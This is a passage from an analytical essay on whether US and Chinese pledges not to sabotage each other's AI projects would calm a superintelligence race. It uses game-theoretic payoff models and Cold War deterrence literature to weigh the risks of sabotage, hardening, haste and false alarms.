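A leader can respect a red line only if it knows roughly where the line is. Abecassis thinks Hendrycks and colleagues draw theirs far too late. He argues that a rival has almost no margin for error by the time a state has AI systems that can do all of its AI research. The same systems might write commercial software one month and design a weapon against nuclear forces soon afterwards.

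A leader could also move towards a recursion in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A model that improves at programming will probably improve at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended it. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it further training or better tools. They struggle to predict these gains, and a foreign government would have to predict them from stolen messages. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, bases his objection on how hard such progress is to observe.

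Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be inexact. They point out that laws rely on words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour, and they consider tax law, which avoids such terms, particularly fragile. Governments can clarify their limits in talks, and if talks fail, a minor act of sabotage can warn the other side that it has gone too far. Delaney offers a military parallel. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

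These examples show that ambiguity can deter, although in easier conditions than AI would present. Courts settle what "reasonable" means after a dispute, but no court would rule on whether an AI project had become too autonomous. A pilot can also see the border and turn back, whereas a government whose laboratories were gradually automating their work might sincerely believe it was still within the limit.

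Abecassis would prefer an earlier and more visible line, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor that more easily and would have longer to respond. But to comply, the leader would have to give up much of its ordinary AI industry, which would set it back about as much as being sabotaged. So unless the leader received something in return, such as matching limits on its rival, an early line might deter no better than a late one.

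### Do governments take the idea seriously?

The threat also depends on what political leaders believe about AI. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines the conditions that might tempt states into a preventive war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". That suggests a preventive attack is unlikely while leaders doubt that AI will transform the balance of power.

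Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can scale to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could take Beijing by surprise. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a worried government would need to be very confident in its forecast before treating a training run as an act of war.

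Hendrycks and Khoja point out that beliefs can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Intelligence agencies also need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, or military hackers to prepare attacks on data centres, because that is already their job. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing threats this large have sometimes started preventive wars, but it favours managing the danger through mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

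A change in beliefs would not necessarily strengthen the restraint, though. The forecasts that would persuade a follower to attack would also persuade the leader that a dash was worthwhile. If the leader's expected gain doubles from 10 to 20 while its loss from sabotage stays at 5, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8, so the threat has to become more credible to deter the leader.

No government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, threats and sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were not already visible. Officials may not yet have thought the danger was close, or they may have been preparing in secret. But secret preparations deter the leader in the race only if it suspects them.

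An American think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), came closer to discussing the threat openly in August 2026. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by CNAS's Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers how Washington and Beijing might behave as either approached AGI. None of its nine recommendations is to attack China. The closest is that the United States should run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, which a non-sabotage pledge would still allow.

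Two headlines exaggerated Stokes's study, although it does discuss attacks. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that advice to Stokes. According to the passages TechRadar quoted, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. He describes these as choices a president might face, with armed strikes last.

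A commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times treated the study as a sign of where American policy might be heading. It called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons. "China will not let this fantasy succeed," it added, without explaining how. Wildeford and Delaney expect this kind of vague warning from a state that wants to deter sabotage. The commentary contained no threat to sabotage American projects, which is the threat that would have to restrain the United States.

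This exchange is weak evidence that MAIM exists. Stokes does not speak for the US government, and his call for an exercise suggests that officials still have basic questions to settle. He was also considering what the United States should do if China moved ahead, so the threat would mainly restrain China. But his study shows that specialists with government experience think preventive sabotage deserves planning. He is more cautious than Hendrycks and colleagues about the benefits of building AGI, which he argues would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

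### One analyst's odds

Delaney later tried to estimate how likely the whole argument was to hold. He took the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, although he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. He then divided the argument into three premises and judged each on the assumption that the previous ones were true:

- **70%:** China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This would mean that the Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power.
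- **60%:** China responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months.
- **60%:** The United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

Delaney multiplies these probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) to estimate about a 25% chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer.

His reasons for the last premise are mostly political. He thinks the American public cares little about a decisive strategic advantage but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. China might also agree to slow down in return, which would make backing down easier to accept. But hawks could portray any concession as weakness, and the US government might assume that China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

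The figures are one analyst's judgements and are not based on data. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, but he acknowledges that they affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

The estimate also measures something slightly different from deterrence, because Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks take place and cause the delay. He mentions that the United States might hold back because it fears sabotage, without suffering any, but he does not count that case. Under this definition, his first two figures imply a 42% chance of attacks that delay the United States by at least six months, whether or not it then backs down.

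In the running case, the leader is a year ahead, so a six-month delay would halve its lead if the follower kept its pace. The leader could still win, but it would have less time to pause for safety work before being overtaken. If the two governments instead negotiated a joint slowdown, both would gain time. On Delaney's figures, a Chinese promise never to sabotage American AI would give up perhaps a one-in-four chance of a substantial slowdown, plus whatever caution the threat was already producing in Washington.

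## How could fear of sabotage make a race more dangerous?

A threat of sabotage that is too weak to prevent a dash may still frighten a state into striking first, hiding and hardening its AI project, or hurrying to finish before an attack comes. The case for mutual non-sabotage pledges rests on this possibility. It draws on Cold War writing about arms races and surprise attack, which a few recent papers have applied to superintelligence.

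### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the security dilemma by contrasting states with householders. People who put bars on their windows alarm only burglars. But Britain once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers venison to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to do the same. Similarly, two states can both prefer restraint to a race and still race, because each fears being the only one to hold back. Jervis considers this fear of exploitation the main force behind the dilemma.

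The dilemma gets worse when governments do not realise that they frighten others. At Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt. Hendrycks and Khoja reason in nearly the same way when they treat hardening and a refusal to talk as evidence of a state's intentions, since a state might do both because its rivals have been sabotaging it.

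Governments can also mistake an aggressor for an insecure state. According to Jervis, British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler was an insecure ruler with limited grievances, and their conciliatory policy helped to destroy Europe. If a rival wanted dominance, a pledge not to sabotage its AI projects would relieve no fear and would only make it safer for that rival to race ahead.

If both sides mainly want security, though, Jervis thinks a state can make cooperation more likely by giving up some of its ability to harm the other. A non-sabotage pledge is a weak form of this idea, since the state gives up a declared option but keeps its hackers and missiles. Jervis also warns that the other side may use its new safety to commit hostile acts, the most obvious of which, in an AI race, would be rushing to get ahead.

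### Striking first

Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two sides that both want peace could end up attacking because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. A simple example with invented payoffs shows how this might happen. Two states each choose between waiting and striking the other's AI project. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

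| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. But if an attack is coming, it is better to strike too than to wait for it, perhaps because the data centres also run the cyberweapons that each side would use to hit back. Let *q* be the chance that the other state strikes. The expected payoffs are then

Waiting: 4 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 4 − 4*q*

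Striking: 3 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 3 − 2*q*

Waiting is better than striking when *q* is below 0.5. At 0.6, waiting is worth 1.6 and striking 1.8, so a state that would prefer peace attacks anyway. If a pledge lowers its estimate to 0.3, waiting is worth 2.8 and striking only 2.4. A promise that both sides believe can therefore prevent a war without changing what either side wants or which weapons it has.

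The result changes if a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. If we raise the 3 to 5, striking is worth 5 − 4*q*, which is always 1 more than waiting. Even a state that fully trusted its rival would attack, so a promise alone would not prevent an attack.

Schelling suggests a remedy for this second case in his fuller treatment, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). If better alarms make surprise work only half the time, and a failed surprise is worth 1, the average payoff from striking falls from 5 back to 3, and waiting can again be the better choice. Schelling compares the two sides to wary business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In an essay from the same period, reprinted in Daedalus, Schelling (2005) called more generally for "military collaboration with potential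 enemies" to make war less likely.

Schelling also found that mutual fear does not always escalate. Suppose each side has some basic chance of attacking, whether through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know these chances. In his main example, the limit is again one half. If both chances are below it, neither side has a reason to attack, so neither needs to worry that the other will attack out of fear. An informal understanding is enough to keep the peace. If either chance is above the limit, both sides attack at once.

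Fear can spiral if people are nervous or their alarms are unreliable. Schelling imagines a householder who meets a burglar downstairs. Each becomes more likely to shoot as the other grows more anxious. Even a calm government that expects an attack can accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. A pledge might persuade officials to wait for better evidence, though it cannot prevent false alarms.

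This argument fits nuclear weapons better than AI projects. A state cannot retaliate with a missile destroyed in its silo, but a state that has lost a data centre may still have hackers and missiles elsewhere. If it can strike as hard after an attack as before one, waiting and then being attacked is worth 1 instead of 0, so waiting is the better choice unless an attack is certain. The fear of striking second is therefore most dangerous when AI projects are themselves important weapons, which they may become but mostly are not yet.

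Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that advanced AI could also make nuclear crises more dangerous. A government might fear a disarming strike. It might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. A no-sabotage pledge that covered only AI projects would do little about either danger.

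### Hiding and hardening

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a leader who relies on secrecy to prevent sabotage faces a dilemma. If foreign spies can get into the project, rivals can steal its work and keep pace, but if they can't, rivals may decide they have to attack. Strict security also tends to concentrate a project in fewer places, where a single strike could do more damage.

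Hardening can change the kind of attack the follower considers. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a well-funded project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and that better surveillance might keep human saboteurs out. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, the follower could threaten only an armed strike. They think this would be dangerously unstable. For example, a government might wrongly believe that a rival was training its most advanced system at a certain data centre, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. The government might then fire missiles at the site to keep its threat credible, and risk nuclear war.

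In the running example, a follower that could once have secretly spoiled a training run would have to choose between launching missiles and doing nothing. A pledge might not prevent this even if it removed the leader's fear of sabotage, because laboratories also have to guard their models against thieves, and many of the same measures keep saboteurs out.

Hardening is also not obviously bad. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first. Likewise, in the two-state example, if hardening raises the payoff for a state struck while waiting from 0 to 0.75, waiting is the better choice until *q* reaches 0.8 instead of 0.5.

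However, a protected AI project may keep advancing towards superintelligence, whereas a missile does not become more powerful in its silo. Hardening can reassure the leader but alarm the follower, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. If the leader believed its rivals' pledge not to sabotage its project, it could at least keep the project more open without expecting an attack in return.

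### Hurrying to finish

A state that expects sabotage has a reason to finish quickly, because a shorter project gives its enemies less time to act. Suppose the leader can build a powerful system carefully in 24 months, with a 5% risk of losing control of it, or rush the work in 12 months, with a 20% risk. Each month there is some chance that an attack ends the project. The table shows the leader's chance of finishing with the system under control. The figures are invented and only illustrate how the choice can change.

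| Monthly chance of a successful attack | Careful project | Rushed project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for either project | 28% | 43% | Rush |
| 1% for either project | 75% | 71% | Take care |
| 5% if careful, 12% if rushed | 28% | 17% | Take care |

The first two rows show the argument for a pledge. When the threat is constant, the leader does better to rush, even though rushing makes it four times as likely to lose control of the result. If a pledge lowers the monthly risk of sabotage to 1%, the leader does better to be careful.

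The third row shows how Hendrycks and Khoja might respond. If the leader believes that, under a red line at an intelligence recursion, a reckless project will draw more attacks than a careful one, the threat discourages haste. Fear's effect therefore depends heavily on what the leader thinks will provoke an attack. The leader should hurry if it thinks any progress might, and slow down if it thinks only rushing would.

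Haste adds to the danger because safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* considers a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers would then have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Racing also makes testing less useful, since finding that a system is dangerous helps little if its developer is unwilling to stop.

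A state that races may also persuade its rivals that they have to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in an AI race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could start a race by trying to win one. But a state that hurries because it fears being overtaken will not slow down just because it has less reason to fear sabotage.

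Katzke and Futerman also note that a follower may choose not to attack if it believes it can still win. But this requires a race so close that neither state can spare time for safety work. A government might therefore avoid a war over AI but increase the risk of losing control of it.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

People justify a race by assuming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A race would invite attack and risk a loss of control, and even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

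They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

If *r* is the chance that the other state races, these payoffs make holding back worth 10 × (1 − *r*) and racing worth 2 − *r*. Holding back is better as long as *r* is below 8/9, or about 0.89, so a state could be fairly sure its rival was cheating and still have reason to hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement would not need perfect verification.

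The conclusion depends on a low payoff for winning alone. *Against racing to AGI* sets that payoff higher. In one of its tables, before it considers what deterrence and cooperation could add, racing alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint. Racing together is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. With these payoffs, even a slight doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. The two papers differ largely on how likely the winner is to survive and enjoy its victory, which neither can test.

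Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence, and a non-sabotage pledge could undermine that agreement. They expect the agreement to need little enforcement, partly because states would know that a secret project could start a war. If a non-sabotage pledge made war less likely, it would also make cheating less risky for the state that cheats.

Suppose the lower risk of war raises the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 6 and for racing together from 1 to 3. Holding back is the better choice only while *r* is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Restraint is still possible, but it needs considerably more trust. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore supports a non-sabotage pledge mainly as part of an agreement that also limits superintelligence projects.

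### Fear of sabotage and fear of domination

A state in an AI race may fear that rivals will sabotage its project, and also that a rival's project will succeed and leave it defenceless. In the running case, the leader has more reason to fear sabotage and the follower has more reason to fear a rival's success, although the leader may worry about being overtaken. A non-sabotage pledge relieves only the fear of sabotage.

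Katzke and Futerman give an example of how powerful the fear of losing the race can be. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. A Chinese promise not to attack American data centres would not change either percentage.

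The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on a similar fear. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States was strong enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A mutual promise not to interfere with each other's weapons laboratories would have done little to settle that disagreement.

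A pledge not to sabotage rivals might even make the fear of domination worse. If the leader dashes ahead, a follower that has made the pledge can only race, bargain or submit. By the time it notices the dash, it may be too late to catch up. It could still threaten retaliation elsewhere, but a leader that expects to be invincible soon might not concede much.

The two-state example can include this fear. Suppose the follower thinks that if it leaves the leader alone, there is a 30% chance that the leader will dash and dominate it, an outcome worth 0 to the follower. Peace is then worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the follower instead of 4, while striking first is still worth 3 if it stops the dash. The follower now prefers to attack whenever it puts the chance of domination above 25%, even if it is certain that the leader will never attack it.

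Fear of being overtaken can also undo the pledge's effect on the leader. With a 1% monthly risk of sabotage, a careful project succeeds 75% of the time and a rushed one 71%. But if the careful project's extra year gives the follower a 10% chance of finishing first, its success rate falls to 67%, below the rushed project's 71%, so the leader still rushes.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that such tensions come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, applies here too. They consider escalation unavoidable unless states make cooperative arrangements. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, covert sabotage gives a frightened state an option short of war. A follower that had kept its pledge and prepared no means of covert sabotage might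 find in a crisis that missiles were its only remaining option.

The reply is more convincing about the fear of domination than about states that hide, harden or rush their projects specifically to avoid sabotage, since a weaker threat would give those states less reason to do so. Even talk of attacks can cause alarm, as the Chinese reaction to the CNAS study showed, although an angry commentary is a much milder response than hiding a data centre.

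It is also unclear whether the fear of domination would lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

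Despite their worries about hardened projects, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI development for a while and give researchers more time to work on safety. But a long standoff might encourage states to train AI systems to fight for power against their rivals, which could make those systems harder to control. They cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

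### Whose promise would calm the race?

How a pledge affects each state's fears depends on who makes it. The table covers the case where both states believe the pledge and the leader is still ahead.

| Who renounces sabotage | Fear of sabotage | Fear of the rival's success |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | Falls for the follower | Rises for the leader, which can no longer stop the follower from overtaking it |
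| Follower only | Falls for the leader | Rises for the follower, which can no longer stop a dash |
| Both | Falls for both | Rises for both, probably more for the follower |

A unilateral pledge can fail to prevent an attack if the wrong state makes it. In Schelling's model, both sides attack if either one's basic chance of attacking is above the limit. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the follower will strike and a 10% chance that the leader will, with a limit of 50% as before. The leader strikes to protect itself, and the follower, expecting this, strikes too. A pledge by the leader would not prevent this, because the follower's basic chance would still be above the limit, but a pledge by the follower would if it lowered that chance to 40%.

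But the follower also gives up the most by making that promise. In return, a mutual pledge would make its own AI project safer from sabotage, though that may matter little to a state that expects to lose the race anyway. The follower would have more reason to agree if the leader also accepted limits on its own project, such as a ban on starting an intelligence recursion.

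## How does the visibility of a rival's progress change the answer?

The threat of sabotage can discourage a dash only if rivals can tell a dash from ordinary AI work. If they often confuse the two, a leader that holds back may be attacked anyway, so it gains less by holding back. Renouncing sabotage could therefore remove a useful restraint if each side can follow the other's progress accurately and early enough, but otherwise it could remove a pointless danger.

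### Four ways to misjudge a rival

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the great powers could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. One reason is that they might measure the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to track, but he thinks that better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers had on their leading systems. Its release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 was nowhere near superintelligence, but it suggests that a government can know roughly how many chips its rival has and still misjudge what the rival can do with them.

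Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before any rival understood what had happened, because spying, inspecting and preparing an attack all take time. Mazarr similarly argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking at all. How much this matters depends on how long an intelligence recursion would last. Rivals would have several chances to find out what was going on if it took the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but almost none if it took the "minutes, hours, or days" of the fastest scenario Arnold cites.

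Intelligence services would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in allied European countries, some of them with more than one site. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted verification will help in the far future, when AI development may need less hardware and be less centralised. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after a rival has passed the critical thresholds.

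The last problem Arnold raises is that watching a rival can make the race worse. A spy who reads a laboratory's files to check its progress can also copy them, which helps the spy's own country catch up. The laboratory's government may respond with more secrecy, or with false information that makes the laboratory's progress look slower than it is. Arnold considers such deception rational for a state that fears sabotage, although it would alarm the other side if discovered. The Cold War superpowers tolerated some spying on each other, but he notes that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation.

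### False alarms and missed dashes

A government that cannot see a rival's progress clearly can overestimate or underestimate it. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. That mistake could lead to an unnecessary attack. In another example, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture until it is too late to respond, which could leave the United States facing a rival with superintelligence.

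Even purpose-built warning systems make such mistakes. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, mentions numerous occasions when American or Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack. Those systems were built to detect missile launches, which are distinct events. Analysts looking for a rival's dash would have to interpret purchases, hiring and stolen messages, most of which would also fit an ordinary commercial project.

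False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the analysts are fairly good, because dashes are rare. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader is dashing. If its analysts flag 90% of dashes and 10% of ordinary projects, they should expect nine correct alarms and nine false ones in 100 such situations. If they flag only 60% of dashes and 30% of ordinary projects, they should expect six correct alarms and 27 false ones. A government that attacked at every alarm would then hit a restrained rival more than four times as often as a dashing one.

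Officials who understood this might decide not to attack at all. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. Arnold fears that officials would reach the opposite conclusion, because failing to notice a rival's dash for superintelligence could mean permanent domination, and a mistaken attack might seem less bad. He describes a spiral of fear much like the one Schelling analysed, set off by signs that superintelligence is close. Poor visibility could plausibly make the follower either passive or quick to attack, depending on whether it fears war or losing the race more.

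In her collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that accelerating AGI development could make relations more stable by bringing clarity. Governments would spend less time guessing about each other, but they would also have less time for safety work. If Arnold is right about speed, the rival's progress would also be harder to follow during the uncertain period.

### Adding false alarms to the threshold

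The earlier calculation assumed that rivals would leave a restrained leader alone. To drop that assumption, let *t* be the chance that a rival successfully sabotages the leader's project if the leader dashes, and *f* the chance that a rival does so if the leader holds back. As before, *G* is what the leader gains from an undisturbed dash and *L* what it loses from a successful attack. For simplicity, an attack costs *L* in both cases. The expected values are now

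Dashing: (1 − *t*) × *G* − *t* × *L*

Holding back: −*f* × *L*

The leader does at least as well by holding back when

*t* × (*G* + *L*) ≥ *G* + *f* × *L*

If *f* is zero, this is the old threshold. The same condition can be written as

(*t* − *f*) × *L* ≥ (1 − *t*) × *G*

The left side is the extra loss the leader should expect from sabotage if it dashes, and the right side is its expected gain from dashing. The strength of the threat therefore depends on the difference between *t* and *f*. If rivals are equally likely to sabotage the leader whether or not it dashes, the left side is zero. Any leader with something to gain will then dash, unless the sabotage is certain to succeed.

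With *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, false alarms raise the minimum *t* required from 0.67 to 0.7 if *f* is 0.1, and to 0.77 if *f* is 0.3.

A follower with a poor view can't solve this problem by attacking on weaker evidence. Suppose this raises *t* to 0.9 but also raises *f* to 0.7. The leader then expects to lose 3.5 whether it dashes or holds back, so the threat gives it no reason to prefer restraint, even though it would stop nine dashes in ten. To raise *t* without also raising *f*, the follower needs better information.

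### Three views of the same race

A pledge that the follower keeps and the leader believes reduces both *t* and *f* to zero. Its effect on the leader's decision depends on what those chances were before. The table shows three illustrative cases, all with *L* = 5.

| | Clear view | Poor view | Hidden projects are safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from an undisturbed dash, *G* | 10 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Chance of being hit when dashing, *t* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
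| Chance of being hit when restrained, *f* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Without a pledge: dashing is worth | −3.5 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Without a pledge: holding back is worth | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| With a pledge: dashing is worth | 10 | 10 | −0.5 |
| With a pledge: holding back is worth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader's choice without → with a pledge | Holds back → dashes | Dashes → dashes | Dashes → holds back |

When the follower can see the leader's progress clearly, it nearly always recognises a dash and rarely attacks by mistake. The leader wants to dash but expects to lose by doing so, so the threat of sabotage deters it, and a pledge to renounce sabotage removes a real check. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to create this situation with the inspections and agreed thresholds they propose.

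When the follower has a poor view of the leader's progress, the leader dashes whether or not the follower has renounced sabotage. The pledge mainly benefits leaders that would have held back for their own reasons, because they no longer face a 30% chance of a mistaken attack. But it also lets every dash continue, whereas sabotage would have stopped 60% of them even though the threat of it deterred no one.

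The third case reverses the argument for MAIM. The leader thinks a dash would be slightly worse than holding back, perhaps because it fears losing control of the system. But it also thinks its ordinary, open project is four times as likely to be attacked as a secret one. It dashes in secret because that seems safer, so the threat of attack causes the dash it was supposed to prevent. Once the follower promises not to attack, the leader no longer has this reason to dash.

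These results also depend on *G*, the leader's gain from a dash. With the clear view's values of *t* and *f*, the threat of sabotage restrains any leader whose *G* is between 0 and 40. With the poor view's values, it restrains only those whose *G* is between 0 and 3.75, so some deterrence remains. In the third case, the threat pushes leaders into a dash if their *G* is between about −1.67 and 0. Leaders with a higher *G* would have dashed anyway, and those with a lower *G* hold back despite the threat. Fear of sabotage is therefore most likely to cause a dash when the leader is nearly undecided.

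The third case may be uncommon while a dash needs enormous data centres, because a leader would struggle to hide the dash well enough to bring *t* below *f*. It would become more likely if smaller or more scattered facilities were enough. A leader making a dash might then move its most advanced work underground, while a restrained leader left its commercial data centres at known addresses.

A leader might instead begin a recursion in the buildings where it already serves customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of a pause in AI development in which a developer divides one pool of chips among serving customers, research on more capable systems and safety research. If the developer moved chips from customers to research, satellite images would probably show no change. The follower would then have about the same chance of attacking whether or not the leader was dashing,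 so *t* and *f* would be nearly equal. Sabotage could still stop projects, but the threat of it would hardly affect the leader's choice.

### The cost of being seen

Even if clear visibility makes the threat work better and mistakes less likely, governments may resist it because openness can expose a project to theft and attack. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also reveal its weaknesses. If the state fears that exposure more than an arms race, it will refuse inspections.

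According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Katzke and Futerman also discuss, the trade-off is hardest when a technology has both civilian and military uses. The more alike the two uses look, the more intrusively inspectors have to search. If the technology has also spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, an intrusive search is likely to uncover things unrelated to the agreement.

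Katzke and Futerman conclude that states probably can't control AI in general but may be able to control superintelligence projects. They expect these projects to need the largest data centres and to remain separate from the rest of the economy until they succeed. Rivals can already see construction on that scale, so confirming it would reveal little. States could further reduce the risk of revealing information by training the most advanced models on separate computers from those that run military AI.

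This is persuasive for a project that needs its own enormous site, but less so for an intelligence recursion, because a company might automate its research with the same models and chips it uses in its products. Inspectors would then have to look at how the company uses its computers, which would bring them much closer to its commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many places or reach superintelligence with much less hardware.

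The three cases also show which leaders would want rivals to see their progress. Suppose inspections would turn the poor view into the clear one. A leader with nothing to gain from a dash would hold back under either view, and inspections would cut its expected loss from mistaken attacks from 1.5 to 0.5. It should accept inspectors unless it expects to lose more than 1 from the secrets they might learn. A leader with *G* = 10 would do worse under inspections, because it could get 1 by dashing in the poor view but would lose 0.5 by holding back in the clear one. It would prefer secrecy even if the inspectors stole nothing.

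A refusal to open a project to outsiders is only weak evidence of bad intentions, since a peaceful leader may refuse for fear of theft. A floor plan or a schedule of training runs could help show that the project is harmless, but it could also show a saboteur where and when to strike.

A pledge not to sabotage would change these incentives in both directions. The restrained leader would have less reason to accept inspections, because it would no longer need them to protect itself from a mistaken attack. But if it trusted the pledge, it would worry less that inspectors were picking targets for sabotage. It would still fear theft, because the pledge allows spying. Whether the pledge led to more openness would therefore depend on whether governments had been secretive mainly for fear of sabotage or of theft.

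### Does better information always help?

Formal models of preventive war give some support to the contrast between the first two cases. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in arms and a rival that can attack to stop it. When the rival sees the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters the state from arming and there is peace. When the investment may be hidden, the state is tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive proof. In the model, the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to fall on states that were not arming. Applied to AI, this means better sabotage methods would not make up for poor intelligence and might make mistaken attacks more common.

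Research on AI races is more mixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models several teams that sacrifice safety to finish first, and the danger increases when they know more about one another's capabilities. But each team chooses only once, so none can slow down after seeing a rival do so, and the model doesn't include sabotage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later examined how uncertainty about capabilities affects safety and, as Gan notes, how much depends on how decisive a win would be. A team could plausibly be frightened into taking risks if it knew a rival was close behind, but it could relax if it knew the rival had stopped.

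The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the second possibility in *Racing to Ruin*. They model two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a technology that could end in disaster, and suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the disaster risk eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, neither firm will advance the technology beyond a certain level. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

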